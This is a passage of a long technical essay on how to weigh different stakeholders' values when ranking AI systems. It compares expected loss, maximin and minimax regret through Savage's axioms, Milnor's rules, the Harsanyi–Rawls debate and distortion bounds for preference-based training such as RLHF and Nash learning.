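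Fixing the zero point also leaves the unit open. If the status quo gives our two stakeholders (0.1, 0.05), their gains are (0.5, 0.15) from a and (0.2, 0.35) from b. The smallest gain is 0.15 under a and 0.2 under b, so the rule picks b. If we double the second stakeholder's utilities, the smallest gains become 0.3 under a and 0.2 under b, and the rule switches to a. Similarly, an agent that can divide its effort would put most of it into whichever utility function is hardest to raise above zero, and the choice of unit affects how hard each one appears to raise.

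Multiplying the gains removes the problem of units. The product of everyone's gains, called Nash social welfare, is 0.075 for a and 0.070 for b. Doubling one person's utilities doubles both products, so a stays ahead. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) proves this for any number of people, using the average of each person's available options as the baseline. It also gives a two-person example of how a mechanism based on the raw scale of people's reports can be exploited. But the product depends heavily on the baseline. If the second stakeholder's status quo were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the products would be 0.05 for a and 0.06 for b, putting b ahead.

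### What comparisons between answers reveal

Developers of language models usually have no utilities to rescale. They show people two answers and record which one each person prefers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average utility a training method can lose by learning only from such comparisons. They adapted a measure from voting theory called *distortion*:

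distortion = the largest value, over all possible populations, of (best attainable average utility) / (average utility that the method delivers)

A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best attainable average.

The model assumes that each user has a utility function u with values between 0 and 1. Users make mistakes, so a user picks answer x over answer y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, and β measures how closely users' choices follow their utilities.

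How often people make mistakes shows how much they care about the difference between two options. Someone who picks x over y 99% of the time cares more than someone who picks it 55% of the time, and enough comparisons from one person would reveal that person's utilities, apart from the zero point. But a developer may get only one comparison from each user, and so sees only how often x beats y across all users. These win rates would still reveal the difference in average utility if the choice probability rose in a straight line with the utility gap, but they don't because σ is a curve.

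Gölz and colleagues prove that this makes some loss unavoidable, even with unlimited users. In their proof, a small minority has a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for the rest, while everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special answer and a tiny utility for each of the others. At β = 4.6, for example, the minority could be 2.3% of users, and the majority's tiny utility could be 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one then cancel out, so the special answer wins half of its comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for any other answer. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly, so no method can find the special answer in a long list except by luck.

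The size of the loss follows from the curve. A tiny utility gap ε moves the choice probability by about βε/4, while a gap of 1 moves it by only σ(β) − 1/2. Per unit of utility, weak preferences therefore affect the win rates more than strong ones, by a factor of

(β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2) = (β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

| β | Chance of picking the best answer over the worst | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
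| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 quite a reasonable worst-case guarantee. The factor rises with β because people who answer more consistently reveal less about how strongly they feel. Error-free comparisons reveal nothing about intensity, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Gölz and colleagues note that, in that case, the distortion of even the best randomised voting rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. Such a bound is of little use for language models because their space of options is extremely large, as *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) points out. The factor above depends only on β, so it does not grow with the number of options.

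### How training methods compare

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other permitted policy. Such a policy exists because the contest is symmetric. Gölz and colleagues then use the two slopes of the curve to bound any win rate:

win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × (average utility of x) − (σ(β) − 1/2) × (average utility of y)

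Let x be the Nash policy and y the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The left side is then at least zero, so y's average utility is at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) times x's. This factor matches the lower bound, so no method that gets one comparison per user can have a better guarantee. If users make several comparisons, the lower bound still applies to Nash learning and the standard methods, but it might not apply to a more elaborate method.

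The standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), fits one reward score to each answer, as if a single user had made all the comparisons, and then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. Developers usually also keep the model close to its starting version, the *reference policy*. Without that restriction, RLHF picks the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is then worse than Nash learning's. It is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the factor, or about 5.5 at β = 4.6. In their model, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward scores, is equivalent to RLHF and so has the same distortion.

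With the restriction, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three answers, X, Y and Z. Most users love Z, like X slightly and get nothing from Y, while a tiny minority wants only Y. Z appears in the comparisons far more often than the other two, so the reward scores depend mainly on how X and Y do against Z. Y can do slightly better against Z because its few supporters prefer it so strongly, even though X has a far higher average utility. The reference policy almost never produces Z, and the model must stay close to that policy, so RLHF effectively has to choose between X and Y, and it chooses Y. If the pairs shown to users are correlated, the distortion has no upper limit.

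In a later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to the mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the reference policy produces. They find that when the two match and the method also clips extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion is at worst proportional to β, as it is for Nash learning. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) The source of the comparison data therefore matters in practice, as well as the developer's choice of method.

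### An average inside a worst case

Distortion combines the two criteria by averaging over the people in a population and then taking the worst case over possible populations. A method with low distortion needs no prior over populations, but it can still neglect a minority. In the 90/10 population of the previous section, a method that returns A achieves the highest possible average utility, so its ratio is 1, even though one user in ten would be far better off with B. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient when users differ. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to separate groups.

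Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale, which we can't learn from comparisons. In the population with the special answer, the highest average utility is 2.34 times the others, but only 0.013 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to every utility would reduce the ratio to 1.013 without changing any comparison.

The model also assumes an answer to the question of units by giving everyone the same β. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how closely choices track expected utility, proves that doubling a person's utilities has the same effect on their choices as doubling their sensitivity to utility. Fixing the ends of the utility scale at 0 and 1 separates the two by convention. If the second stakeholder in the first example answers more consistently than the first, a model with a common β will treat the second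 stakeholder's preferences as stronger, and a multiplier above 1.5 is enough to change the chosen system. Someone who cares just as much but chooses less consistently, perhaps because the answers are long or technical, would count for less.

Developers could ask people how strongly they feel. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) studies this for votes in which each person's loss is their distance from the chosen option. It explains that reports of intensity allow a distortion below 3, the lowest that non-random rules can guarantee using only rankings. Developers could also use numerical ratings, but two people who both rate an answer 8 out of 10 may not value it equally, so developers would still have to assume that people use the scale in the same way.

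## Do the axioms of rational choice favour expected loss?

An evaluator who has chosen a common scale for losses still has to choose a criterion. Decision theorists have tried to settle that choice with *axioms*, simple conditions that any sensible pattern of choices should meet. Savage proved that a person whose choices meet seven such conditions acts as though she were maximising expected utility, which amounts to minimising expected loss. Minimax regret fails one of the simplest conditions, because adding an option can change how it ranks two existing ones. But Savage's result concerns one person's choices, and it leaves the prior up to that person.

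### Savage's theorem

Savage describes a decision using *states* of the world, *consequences* and *acts*, where an act assigns a consequence to every state. For the evaluator, choosing a system is an act, and the unknown state is the user's value weighting. His first postulate is that the evaluator can rank all acts without cycles. Savage admitted that he couldn't refute someone who was happy to prefer f to g, g to h and h to f. But he found such a cycle in his own preferences as uncomfortable as a contradiction in his beliefs, and he never had trouble reversing one of the three preferences.

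The second postulate comes from the *sure-thing principle*. For example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to its value. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy now. In the formal version, if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those shared consequences can't affect which act the person prefers.

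Maximin violates this. Suppose there may be three kinds of user. System a gives them utilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 1, and system b gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 1. Maximin prefers b, whose lowest utility is 0.3 rather than 0.2. If the third kind of user got 0 from both systems instead of 1, the lowest utility would be 0 either way and maximin would be indifferent. Minimax regret passes this test when it compares two systems, because a user whom both serve equally well has no regret under either. Its difficulty is with the first postulate, as three other systems show:

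| | First user | Second user | Third user |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| G | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Between F and G, minimax regret picks F, which leaves nobody more than 0.5 short, whereas G leaves the third user 1 short. It picks G over H and H over F for the same reason, so ranking the systems by pairwise comparison produces a cycle.

The other postulates turn a ranking into numbers. To find out which of two eggs a person thinks is more likely to be good, Savage would offer her a dollar if the egg she names is good. One postulate is that her answer doesn't depend on the size of the prize. By the sure-thing principle, her answer also stays the same if the same extra way of winning is added to both bets, so her comparisons are consistent with adding probabilities. Another postulate lets her divide the world into events as unlikely as she likes, such as the possible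 results of a long run of coin tosses, and she can measure the probability of other events against these. Savage showed that the postulates together imply a single probability distribution over states and a utility function that is fixed except for the choice of unit and zero. The person prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

Another postulate, that a person who prefers one consequence to another must do so in every state, fits value weightings badly. Savage considered someone who buys either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic, and who would want the suit only if the picnic were near water. He replied that consequences are experiences, such as a swim with friends or an afternoon on the beach with a useless racket, and that owning a suit isn't a consequence. The worth of a helpful but careless answer likewise depends on who asked for it. The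 evaluator therefore has to describe the consequence as how well the answer serves that user, on a scale that means the same for all users.

So the theorem requires a common scale but can't provide one. A mistake in the scale can be hidden in the prior, because doubling the second stakeholder's utilities has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the odds on that stakeholder.

### Undominated choices and priors

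Another argument for priors starts from a weaker assumption, that one shouldn't choose a dominated option. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. The *complete class theorem*, which goes back to Wald, shows that every undominated option has the highest expected utility under some prior, provided that there are finitely many states and systems and the evaluator can randomise among the systems. Luce and Raiffa (1957) devote a section to such results in a survey of game theory and related models of decision.

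With two stakeholders, a drawing shows why this is true. Each system is a point whose coordinates are the two stakeholders' utilities. Randomising between systems fills in the straight lines between the points, so the available options form a region without dents. An undominated option lies on the upper-right edge of this region, and a straight line can be drawn through it with the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives the relative probabilities of the two stakeholders under which the option is best on average. Conversely, a dominated option can't be best on average under any prior that gives every stakeholder some probability. The weak compromise M′ failed for this reason, since a coin toss between A and B dominated it.

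In the 1971 preface to his book, Savage wrote that careful study of undominated choices leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, though he added that he didn't mean this with mathematical finality. The theorem alone doesn't show that an evaluator must have such probabilities. An evaluator who uses minimax regret and can randomise also chooses an option that is optimal for some prior, namely the least favourable one. The theorem rules out dominated choices, and either criterion can avoid those. It doesn't settle whether the evaluator believes the prior that her choice implies.

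An example that Savage credits to Herman Rubin shows how odd that prior can be. A statistician estimates a proportion from a sample of 100,000, and her loss is the squared error. The usual estimate is the sample proportion, while the minimax estimate is slightly closer to one half. When the true proportion is exactly one half, the usual estimate's expected loss is 0.64% higher than the minimax estimate's. But the minimax estimate does worse whenever the true proportion is more than about 0.04 away from one half. Savage calculates that anyone who puts less than 84% of their probability between 0.4 and 0.6 will prefer the usual estimate. The example also counts against minimax regret, because a perfect estimate would have zero loss, which makes loss and regret the same here.

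### Four rules and the axioms they break

Savage started from axioms and derived a rule. One can also start from several rules and see which axioms each of them breaks. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, did this for four rules in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and published the comparison in 1954. He represented a decision as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. All four rules rank the rows, ignore how the rows and columns are labelled, and prefer a row that is better in every column. They disagree about the following:

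- **New row:** adding an option doesn't change the order of the old ones.
- **Column constant:** adding the same amount to every option's utility in one state doesn't change the order.
- **Repeated column:** listing a state twice doesn't change the order.
- **Mixing:** if two options are equally good, a row halfway between them is no worse.

| Rule | What it maximises or minimises | New row | Column constant | Repeated column | Mixing |
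|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Average utility, with all states equally likely | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wald | Lowest utility (maximin) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hurwicz | A fixed blend of lowest and highest utility | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Savage | Largest regret | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule could have "yes" in every column. A rule that has the properties all four share and also passes the tests for a new row and a column constant must be Laplace's. For example, the options (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5) have the same total. Since labels don't matter, (0.6, 0.2) is as good as (0.2, 0.6), so we can compare (0.2, 0.6) with (0.3, 0.5). Subtracting 0.2 from the first column and 0.5 from the second leaves (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0), which differ only in their labels, so the two original options are equally good. The same steps work for any two options with equal totals, and an option with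 a larger total must therefore rank higher.

This looks like an argument for expected loss with a uniform prior. The statistician Herman Chernoff published a similar result in 1954. He listed the properties that an objective scientist should want from a criterion and found that no criterion had them all. When he dropped one property, the only criterion left treated all states as equally likely. He later recalled that he took this to mean science could not be done objectively, and that he held the paper back for a few years, hoping time would resolve the issue. The axioms seem to have passed between several people in this period. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) points out that Hurwicz characterised his own rule before Milnor's paper appeared, and that he took his axioms from a discussion paper by Chernoff.

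The repeated-column test shows why Chernoff was right to worry. Laplace's rule treats every listed stakeholder as equally likely, so its choice can depend on how the evaluator draws up the list. With a = (0.6, 0.2) and b = (0.3, 0.4), the rule picks a, which averages 0.40 against 0.35 for b. If the evaluator lists the second stakeholder twice, as "parents" and as "patients", although both have the same value weighting, the averages become 0.33 for a and 0.37 for b, and the rule picks b.

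Luce and Raiffa separate the axioms that refer to "complete ignorance" from those that don't. The former include indifference to the labels of states and to repeated columns. An evaluator with usage records isn't completely ignorant, and if the columns stand for people, ignoring repetition means ignoring how many people hold each weighting. If she drops both conditions, keeps the other axioms and adds that small changes in utility never cause jumps in the ranking, she is left with a weighted average and has to supply the weights herself.

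Other authors have used axioms to defend regret. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight desirable properties that no common criterion satisfies together. An iterated form of minimax regret has all eight, but only in decision problems that meet certain conditions, and Nordbrock showed by example that these conditions are needed. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brought the more recent axioms for minimax regret into one framework. In related work, he found that the *independence* axiom separates minimax regret from maximin. Under this axiom, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them is better.

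Suppose that an old system, which gives the two stakeholders (0, 1), will keep answering half of all requests, and the evaluator picks a or b for the other half. The stakeholders would then get (0.3, 0.6) with a and (0.15, 0.7) with b. Maximin favours b when the systems stand alone but a in this mixture, although the old system contributes the same amount with a as with b. Minimax regret favours a both times, because mixing halves every regret. The ranking by expected loss doesn't change either, so independence is an argument against maximin but doesn't help to choose between expected loss and minimax regret.

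### A new system can reverse the order of two old ones

Minimax regret fails an axiom in Milnor's comparison, and this failure directly affects anyone who ranks AI systems. Suppose a developer releases a third system, c, that is excellent for the second stakeholder and useless to the first.

| | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder | Maximal regret, a and b only | Maximal regret, with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
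| a | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| c | 0 | 0.8 | – | 0.6 |

Minimax regret picks a when only a and b are available, but picks b once c is added. Releasing c raises the second stakeholder's best attainable utility from 0.4 to 0.8, which adds 0.4 to that person's regret under both a and b. Because the second stakeholder previously had no regret under b, b's worst-case regret is still lower than a's after the increase. Expected loss ranks a above b whenever the first stakeholder's probability is more than 40%, regardless of which other systems exist.

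An evaluator who ranked a above b in the spring would therefore have to rank b above a in the autumn, although neither system had changed and no user had changed their mind. Any c that gives the first stakeholder nothing and the second more than 0.5 would have this effect. The developer of b could benefit from releasing such a system even if nobody used it. A new release changes regrets only if it beats every earlier system for some stakeholder, so a system that is bad for everyone can't disturb the ranking, although it could when the evaluator divided by each stakeholder's range. This gives some protection, but specialised systems that are best at one thing are common.

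One might blame the reversal on the fact that the evaluator had to pick a single system. A coin toss between a and c gives (0.3, 0.5), which dominates b, so b was a poor choice. But Chernoff's original objection, as Savage reports it, applies even when she can randomise. Savage compares the rule to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore takes a duck instead of a chicken or a ham. The following utilities for two dinner guests produce that behaviour:

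| | First guest | Second guest | Maximal regret, no goose | Maximal regret, with goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ham | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Chicken | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Duck | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Goose | 0 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |

No mixture has a lower maximal regret than chicken in the first case or duck in the second. Someone who maximised expected utility would buy chicken only if they thought the first guest had a 67% to 71% chance of coming, and duck only if they thought the chance was between 30% and 67%. So the customer's implied belief about which guest is coming has changed because of what the butcher has in stock, which is no evidence about the guests.

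Savage thought it absurd, in view of such cases, to say that minimax regret selects the best available act. He added that nobody he knew did say so, and that people used the rule only as a rule of thumb where they had no workable idea of "best". (He also thought the switch to duck would be less strange in a banquet committee looking for a compromise.)

A defender of minimax regret can reply that c is relevant because its release changed what people knew to be possible. Before then, nobody knew that a system could give the second stakeholder 0.8, and the 0.2 from a seemed fairly close to the best possible. Now that 0.8 is known to be achievable, 0.2 looks like neglect of that stakeholder.

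Whether this reply works depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If she is auditing the developer of a, then c is good evidence that the developer could have served the second stakeholder better. But if she is advising a clinic that will install either a or b, the existence of c doesn't change how either system would affect anyone. Moving from a to b still raises the second stakeholder's utility by 0.2 and lowers the first's by 0.3. She may have learned something about a and b from c, for instance that the caution test was easier than the testers had thought, but then she should correct the utilities, and expected loss would reflect the correction too.

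The reply also undermines a ranking that changes with each release. If regret should measure what was attainable, then 0.8 was presumably attainable before anyone built c, and the spring ranking was already wrong when it came out. An evaluator who accepts this should estimate the best attainable utility for each stakeholder and keep that estimate fixed. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.8, b would have come first in the spring too. The notation in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2016) allows for this because it separates the options that determine regret from those the decision maker can choose. Fixed estimates prevent the reversals, but the evaluator then has to defend the estimates. If she uses the same estimate for every stakeholder, the rule becomes maximin.

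A person with one settled prior never lets an extra option change her ranking of the others. Stoye therefore proposes to identify *ambiguity*, the lack of a single trusted prior, with this kind of reversal. On this view, the butcher's customer reverses the ranking because she has no probabilities for the guests. This makes the behaviour easier to understand, although the spring and autumn rankings still conflict.

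### Plans that fail when information arrives

Minimax regret can also lead an evaluator to abandon her own plans. Suppose she knows that a clinic's users all resemble either the first stakeholder or the second, but not which. Without further information, she would install a. She can also run a survey that identifies the right type 90% of the time, and then install a if the result is "first" and b if it is "second". Her expected regret is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 if the users are the first type and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 if they are the second. The maximum is 0.03, compared with 0.2 for installing a regardless, so she adopts the plan.

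The survey result is "second". Both types are still possible, and minimax regret does not take into account that the first is now unlikely. The largest possible regret is still 0.2 for a and 0.3 for b, so she installs a despite the result. An evaluator who instead minimised expected regret, starting from even odds, would now give the first type a 10% chance. Her expected regret would be 0.18 for a and 0.03 for b, so she would install b as planned.

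Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, offer a remedy that does not require a prior. They give each hypothesis a weight, update the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicted new evidence, and scale them so that the best-supported hypothesis has weight 1. The result "second" had a probability of 0.1 if the users are of the first type and 0.9 if they are of the second, so the weights become 1/9 and 1. The evaluator multiplies each regret by its weight before taking the maximum, which gives 0.2 for a and 0.033 for b, so she installs b, as she had planned. If the evidence keeps coming from a stable source, the weights concentrate on the hypothesis closest to the truth, and the rule approaches expected utility maximisation.

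The remedy doesn't cover every case. Suppose there is no survey, and the evaluator plans to toss a coin and install a on heads and b on tails. Her expected regret is 0.15 for the first type and 0.1 for the second, so the maximum is 0.15, compared with 0.2 if she always installs a. If the coin lands tails, her plan is to install b. But the toss carries no evidence about the users, so the weights stay equal and minimax regret again prefers a. This is awkward for the rule because randomising guaranteed that its choice would be optimal for some prior.

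Plans can even collapse when nothing new is learned. In an example from Halpern and Leung, a student has an exam in two days that may be hard or easy. These utilities fit their conditions:

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret, all plans | Largest regret, last two plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 5 | 0 | 4 | – |
| Play, then study | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Play both days | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

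On the first day the student chooses to play and then study. On the second day she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that plan from the comparison, playing again has the lower regret, so she never studies. The cause is the same as with a, b and c, except that here an option is removed rather than added. If she keeps the plan of studying on both days in the comparison, the regrets stay at 3 and 4, and she studies.

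Halpern and Leung prove that this works in general when no information arrives. When information does arrive, the decision maker must still keep the lost options, but her set of probability distributions must also have a particular structure. Roughly, if one distribution in the set supplies the probabilities of what she will learn, and others supply the probabilities given what she learns, the combined distribution must also be in the set. Halpern and Leung also argue that a theorem by Epstein and Le Breton, which seems to leave expected utility as the only way to avoid such reversals, does not rule out regret rules, because one of its assumptions fails for them.

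If the student keeps lost options, she must let a plan that she can't carry out affect what she does, which many decision theorists consider irrational. She could instead predict her own later choices and consider only plans that she will follow. For the evaluator without weights, this would make the survey worthless, because she knows that she will install *a* whatever the results are. She would do better to commit herself to a decision rule, for instance by publishing it before the results come in.

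### How far the axioms reach

These results give a single evaluator good reason to use expected loss if she has a prior she trusts. Expected loss ranks a and b the same way in spring and autumn, and it gives her no reason to ignore her own survey. If she has no such prior, the axioms help her much less. They require her to act as if she had one, but almost any prior would satisfy them. Savage said explicitly that two reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different probabilities, and that his principles would not produce complete agreement.

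Halpern and Leung show how much can depend on this. A delivery robot has fallen down some stairs and broken either one cupcake or ten. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, going back is worth 0, and opening the box to check is worth 5,001 or −4,999. The act with the highest expected utility is to check at even odds, to continue at 51% for one broken cupcake, and to go back at 51% for ten. All three choices are coherent. The acts differ by at most about 200 in expected value at those odds, so choosing the wrong side of 50% loses little if the true odds are close to even. If they aren't, it loses up to 10,000, and coherence doesn't protect against that.

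An evaluator could also refuse to rank a and b until she knows more, but Savage's first postulate forbids this. He considered relaxing it to allow incomparable acts. He conjectured that this would be fruitless, but said that only an enthusiastic attempt would show whether he was right. Anyone who now works with sets of priors is making that attempt in some form.

The axioms also don't require several people to share a prior, or a group to rank systems as one person would. Savage allowed that his "person" might be a family, a corporation or a nation, but a group can fail the first postulate even when all its members satisfy it. Suppose the three users of systems F, G and H vote on each pair. Two prefer G to F, two prefer H to G, and two prefer F to H, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each user's ranking is consistent.

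## Does it matter whether the weights describe uncertainty or disagreement between people?

A prior over value weightings can describe an evaluator's uncertainty about one user's values, disagreement within a population, or a developer's confidence in rival moral views. The strength of the arguments for expected loss and for maximal regret depends on which of these the prior describes.

The assistants are again A = (1.0, 0.2), B = (0.2, 1.0) and M = (0.65, 0.65), with 90% on a helpfulness weight of 0.9 and 10% on a weight of 0.1. A's expected regret is 0.064 and M's is 0.27. If the percentages describe uncertainty about one user, installing A gives her a 90% chance of getting the assistant that suits her best and a 10% chance of getting one that scores 0.64 below it. Even in the second case, the evaluator can truthfully tell her that A was the best choice for her on the evidence.

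If the figures describe 1,000 users, 100 of them are certain to end up 0.64 short, and the benefits of choosing A go to the other 900. A was not the best choice for any of those 100. The philosopher John Rawls thought this difference was fundamental. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he objected that utilitarianism takes a rule that suits one person, who may accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and applies it to a whole society.

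### Harsanyi's case for adding people up

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding up utilities across people. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace one to a few lines in a paper of 1953. The other, now called the aggregation theorem, first appeared in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem has these premises:

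- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- The evaluator's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the evaluator, and if everyone is indifferent, so is she.

It follows that the evaluator's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking:

U = c₁U₁ + c₂U₂ + …

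Here each c is a fixed weight on a person, whereas w is a list of weights on objectives.

To see why, suppose that three systems give two stakeholders utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). A coin toss between the first two systems gives each stakeholder an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and the third system, and the evaluator must be too. Because she judges by expected utility, she values the toss halfway between the first two systems, so she must value the third system at that midpoint as well. The same reasoning works for any two systems and any bias of the coin. Her utility therefore changes at a constant rate along the straight line between any two systems' utility pairs, which means it must be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities plus a constant.

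So an evaluator who thinks (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good can't think (0.5, 0.5) is better, however much she dislikes inequality. Maximin and minimax regret both rank the even system first, so both must violate one of the premises. Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967, arguing that a fair evaluator might prefer the coin toss to giving everything to one person because the toss gives both a chance. Expected utility doesn't allow this preference when the two outcomes are equally good.

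If each person's utility is a weighted sum of the system's scores, U ranks systems in the same order as expected loss does, with the c's (scaled to sum to one) as the prior. But the theorem doesn't determine the c's. An online essay, *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, notes that some people's votes may count for more than others'. The c's also depend on the units in which the evaluator measures each person's utility.

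The theorem also requires people to share the same beliefs about the facts, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions in a footnote. Suppose a hospital can install a new assistant that will suit only one of its two wards. That ward will gain 0.3 in utility and the other will lose 0.4. Each ward is 80% sure that it will be the one that gains, so each expects to gain 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, and both want the assistant. But an evaluator who counts the wards equally knows that their combined utility will fall by 0.1 whichever ward gains. She must either reject a unanimous preference or give up the equally weighted sum.

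*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) reports that Amartya Sen and others objected to using the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, because utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Suppose two cautious stakeholders choose between gambles in a way that reveals each one's utility to be the square root of her well-being. A system that gives one of them well-being of 1 and the other 0 produces more total well-being than a system that gives each 0.3, but a lower sum of utilities (1 versus about 1.10).

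Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) build a reply on a hint from Sen himself. They start with a ranking that adds up individual utilities when there is no risk, and assume it can be extended to gambles while still meeting the theorem's conditions. Any observer who meets those conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted version of that sum. This connects the theorem to utilitarianism, but the weights may be unequal.

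Harsanyi's other argument gives everyone the same weight. An evaluator chooses as though she had an equal chance of becoming each person affected, with that person's circumstances and values. If she maximises expected utility, she will pick the system with the highest average utility. This treats disagreement between people as one person's uncertainty about her own values. If she could become any of the 1,000 users, she would have a 90% chance of being helpfulness-minded, so she would choose A over M, just as an adviser to one unknown user would. For Harsanyi, betting on one person's values is therefore morally like summing over many people.

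*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) allows two readings of the equal chances. They may follow from the principle that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. This is Laplace's rule with one column for each person, so listing the same people under two names no longer changes the result. The equal chances may instead express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. That principle alone doesn't require adding, because minimax regret also treats people interchangeably. The step from equal weight to a sum depends on treating the choice as a gamble, which Rawls disputed.

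Adding up people's utilities doesn't always favour the majority. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as a target for training language models. In one of their examples, 70% of users prefer one answer by a utility of 1, and the other 30% strongly prefer an alternative. If the minority's preference has a strength of 10, the majority's answer has an average utility of 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 relative to the alternative. Expected loss and maximal regret both favour the minority's answer, but standard training picks the majority's. Aouad and colleagues propose a method that recovers the ranking by average utility if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around their mean, which they aren't in this example. In simulations with artificial users, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12%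 to 8%.

### Rawls's maximin and Harsanyi's reply

Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they are. In his *original position*, they must agree on the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their wealth, talents and interests. He accepted that if they used probabilities, equal ones would be reasonable, but he thought they should not use probabilities that had no basis in evidence. He thought they would instead choose by maximin and so adopt the *difference principle*, which judges institutions by how well the worst-off person does. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) presents the dispute as a choice between rules for making decisions without known probabilities.

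Harsanyi replied that maximin amounts to treating it as nearly certain that you will become the worst-off person, and that nothing justifies such certainty. In one of his counterexamples, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent job in Chicago that he would have to fly to. Maximin requires him to take the dull job, however unlikely a plane crash is, because dying in a crash is worse than having a dull job.

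He also applied the difference principle to a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. The principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. It would also require funding a treatment that slightly helped one severely disabled person "no matter how many people" lost their higher education to pay for it.

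Rawls thought such results were right, because favouring whoever benefits most would treat the others as mere means. Harsanyi answered that using someone as a means normally refers to using their body or abilities, not to refusing them a resource they had no prior right to. If refusal did count, neglecting a vital need to meet a trivial one would be even worse.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) wrote that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". He gave reasons for the standard that did not depend on the rule. If he is right, the job example refutes only the rule. The antibiotic example still counts against the standard, because the doctor knows both patients' circumstances.

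Minimax regret does better than maximin in the medical examples. The healthy patient would lose decades of life if the cancer patient got the antibiotic, and the cancer patient would lose months if the healthy patient got it, so under minimax regret the healthy patient should get it. The students should also stay in higher education, because each of them would lose more by leaving than the disabled person would gain. But the New Yorker should still stay at home, because he would lose his life if he chose Chicago and the plane crashed, and only a better job if he chose New York and it didn't.

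The rule therefore gives sensible answers in Harsanyi's conflicts between people, where someone actually bears each loss. But it ignores how unlikely a loss is, so it gives a foolish answer when a single person faces a remote risk. This is a reason to justify the rule by disagreement between people.

### What supports minimising the largest regret

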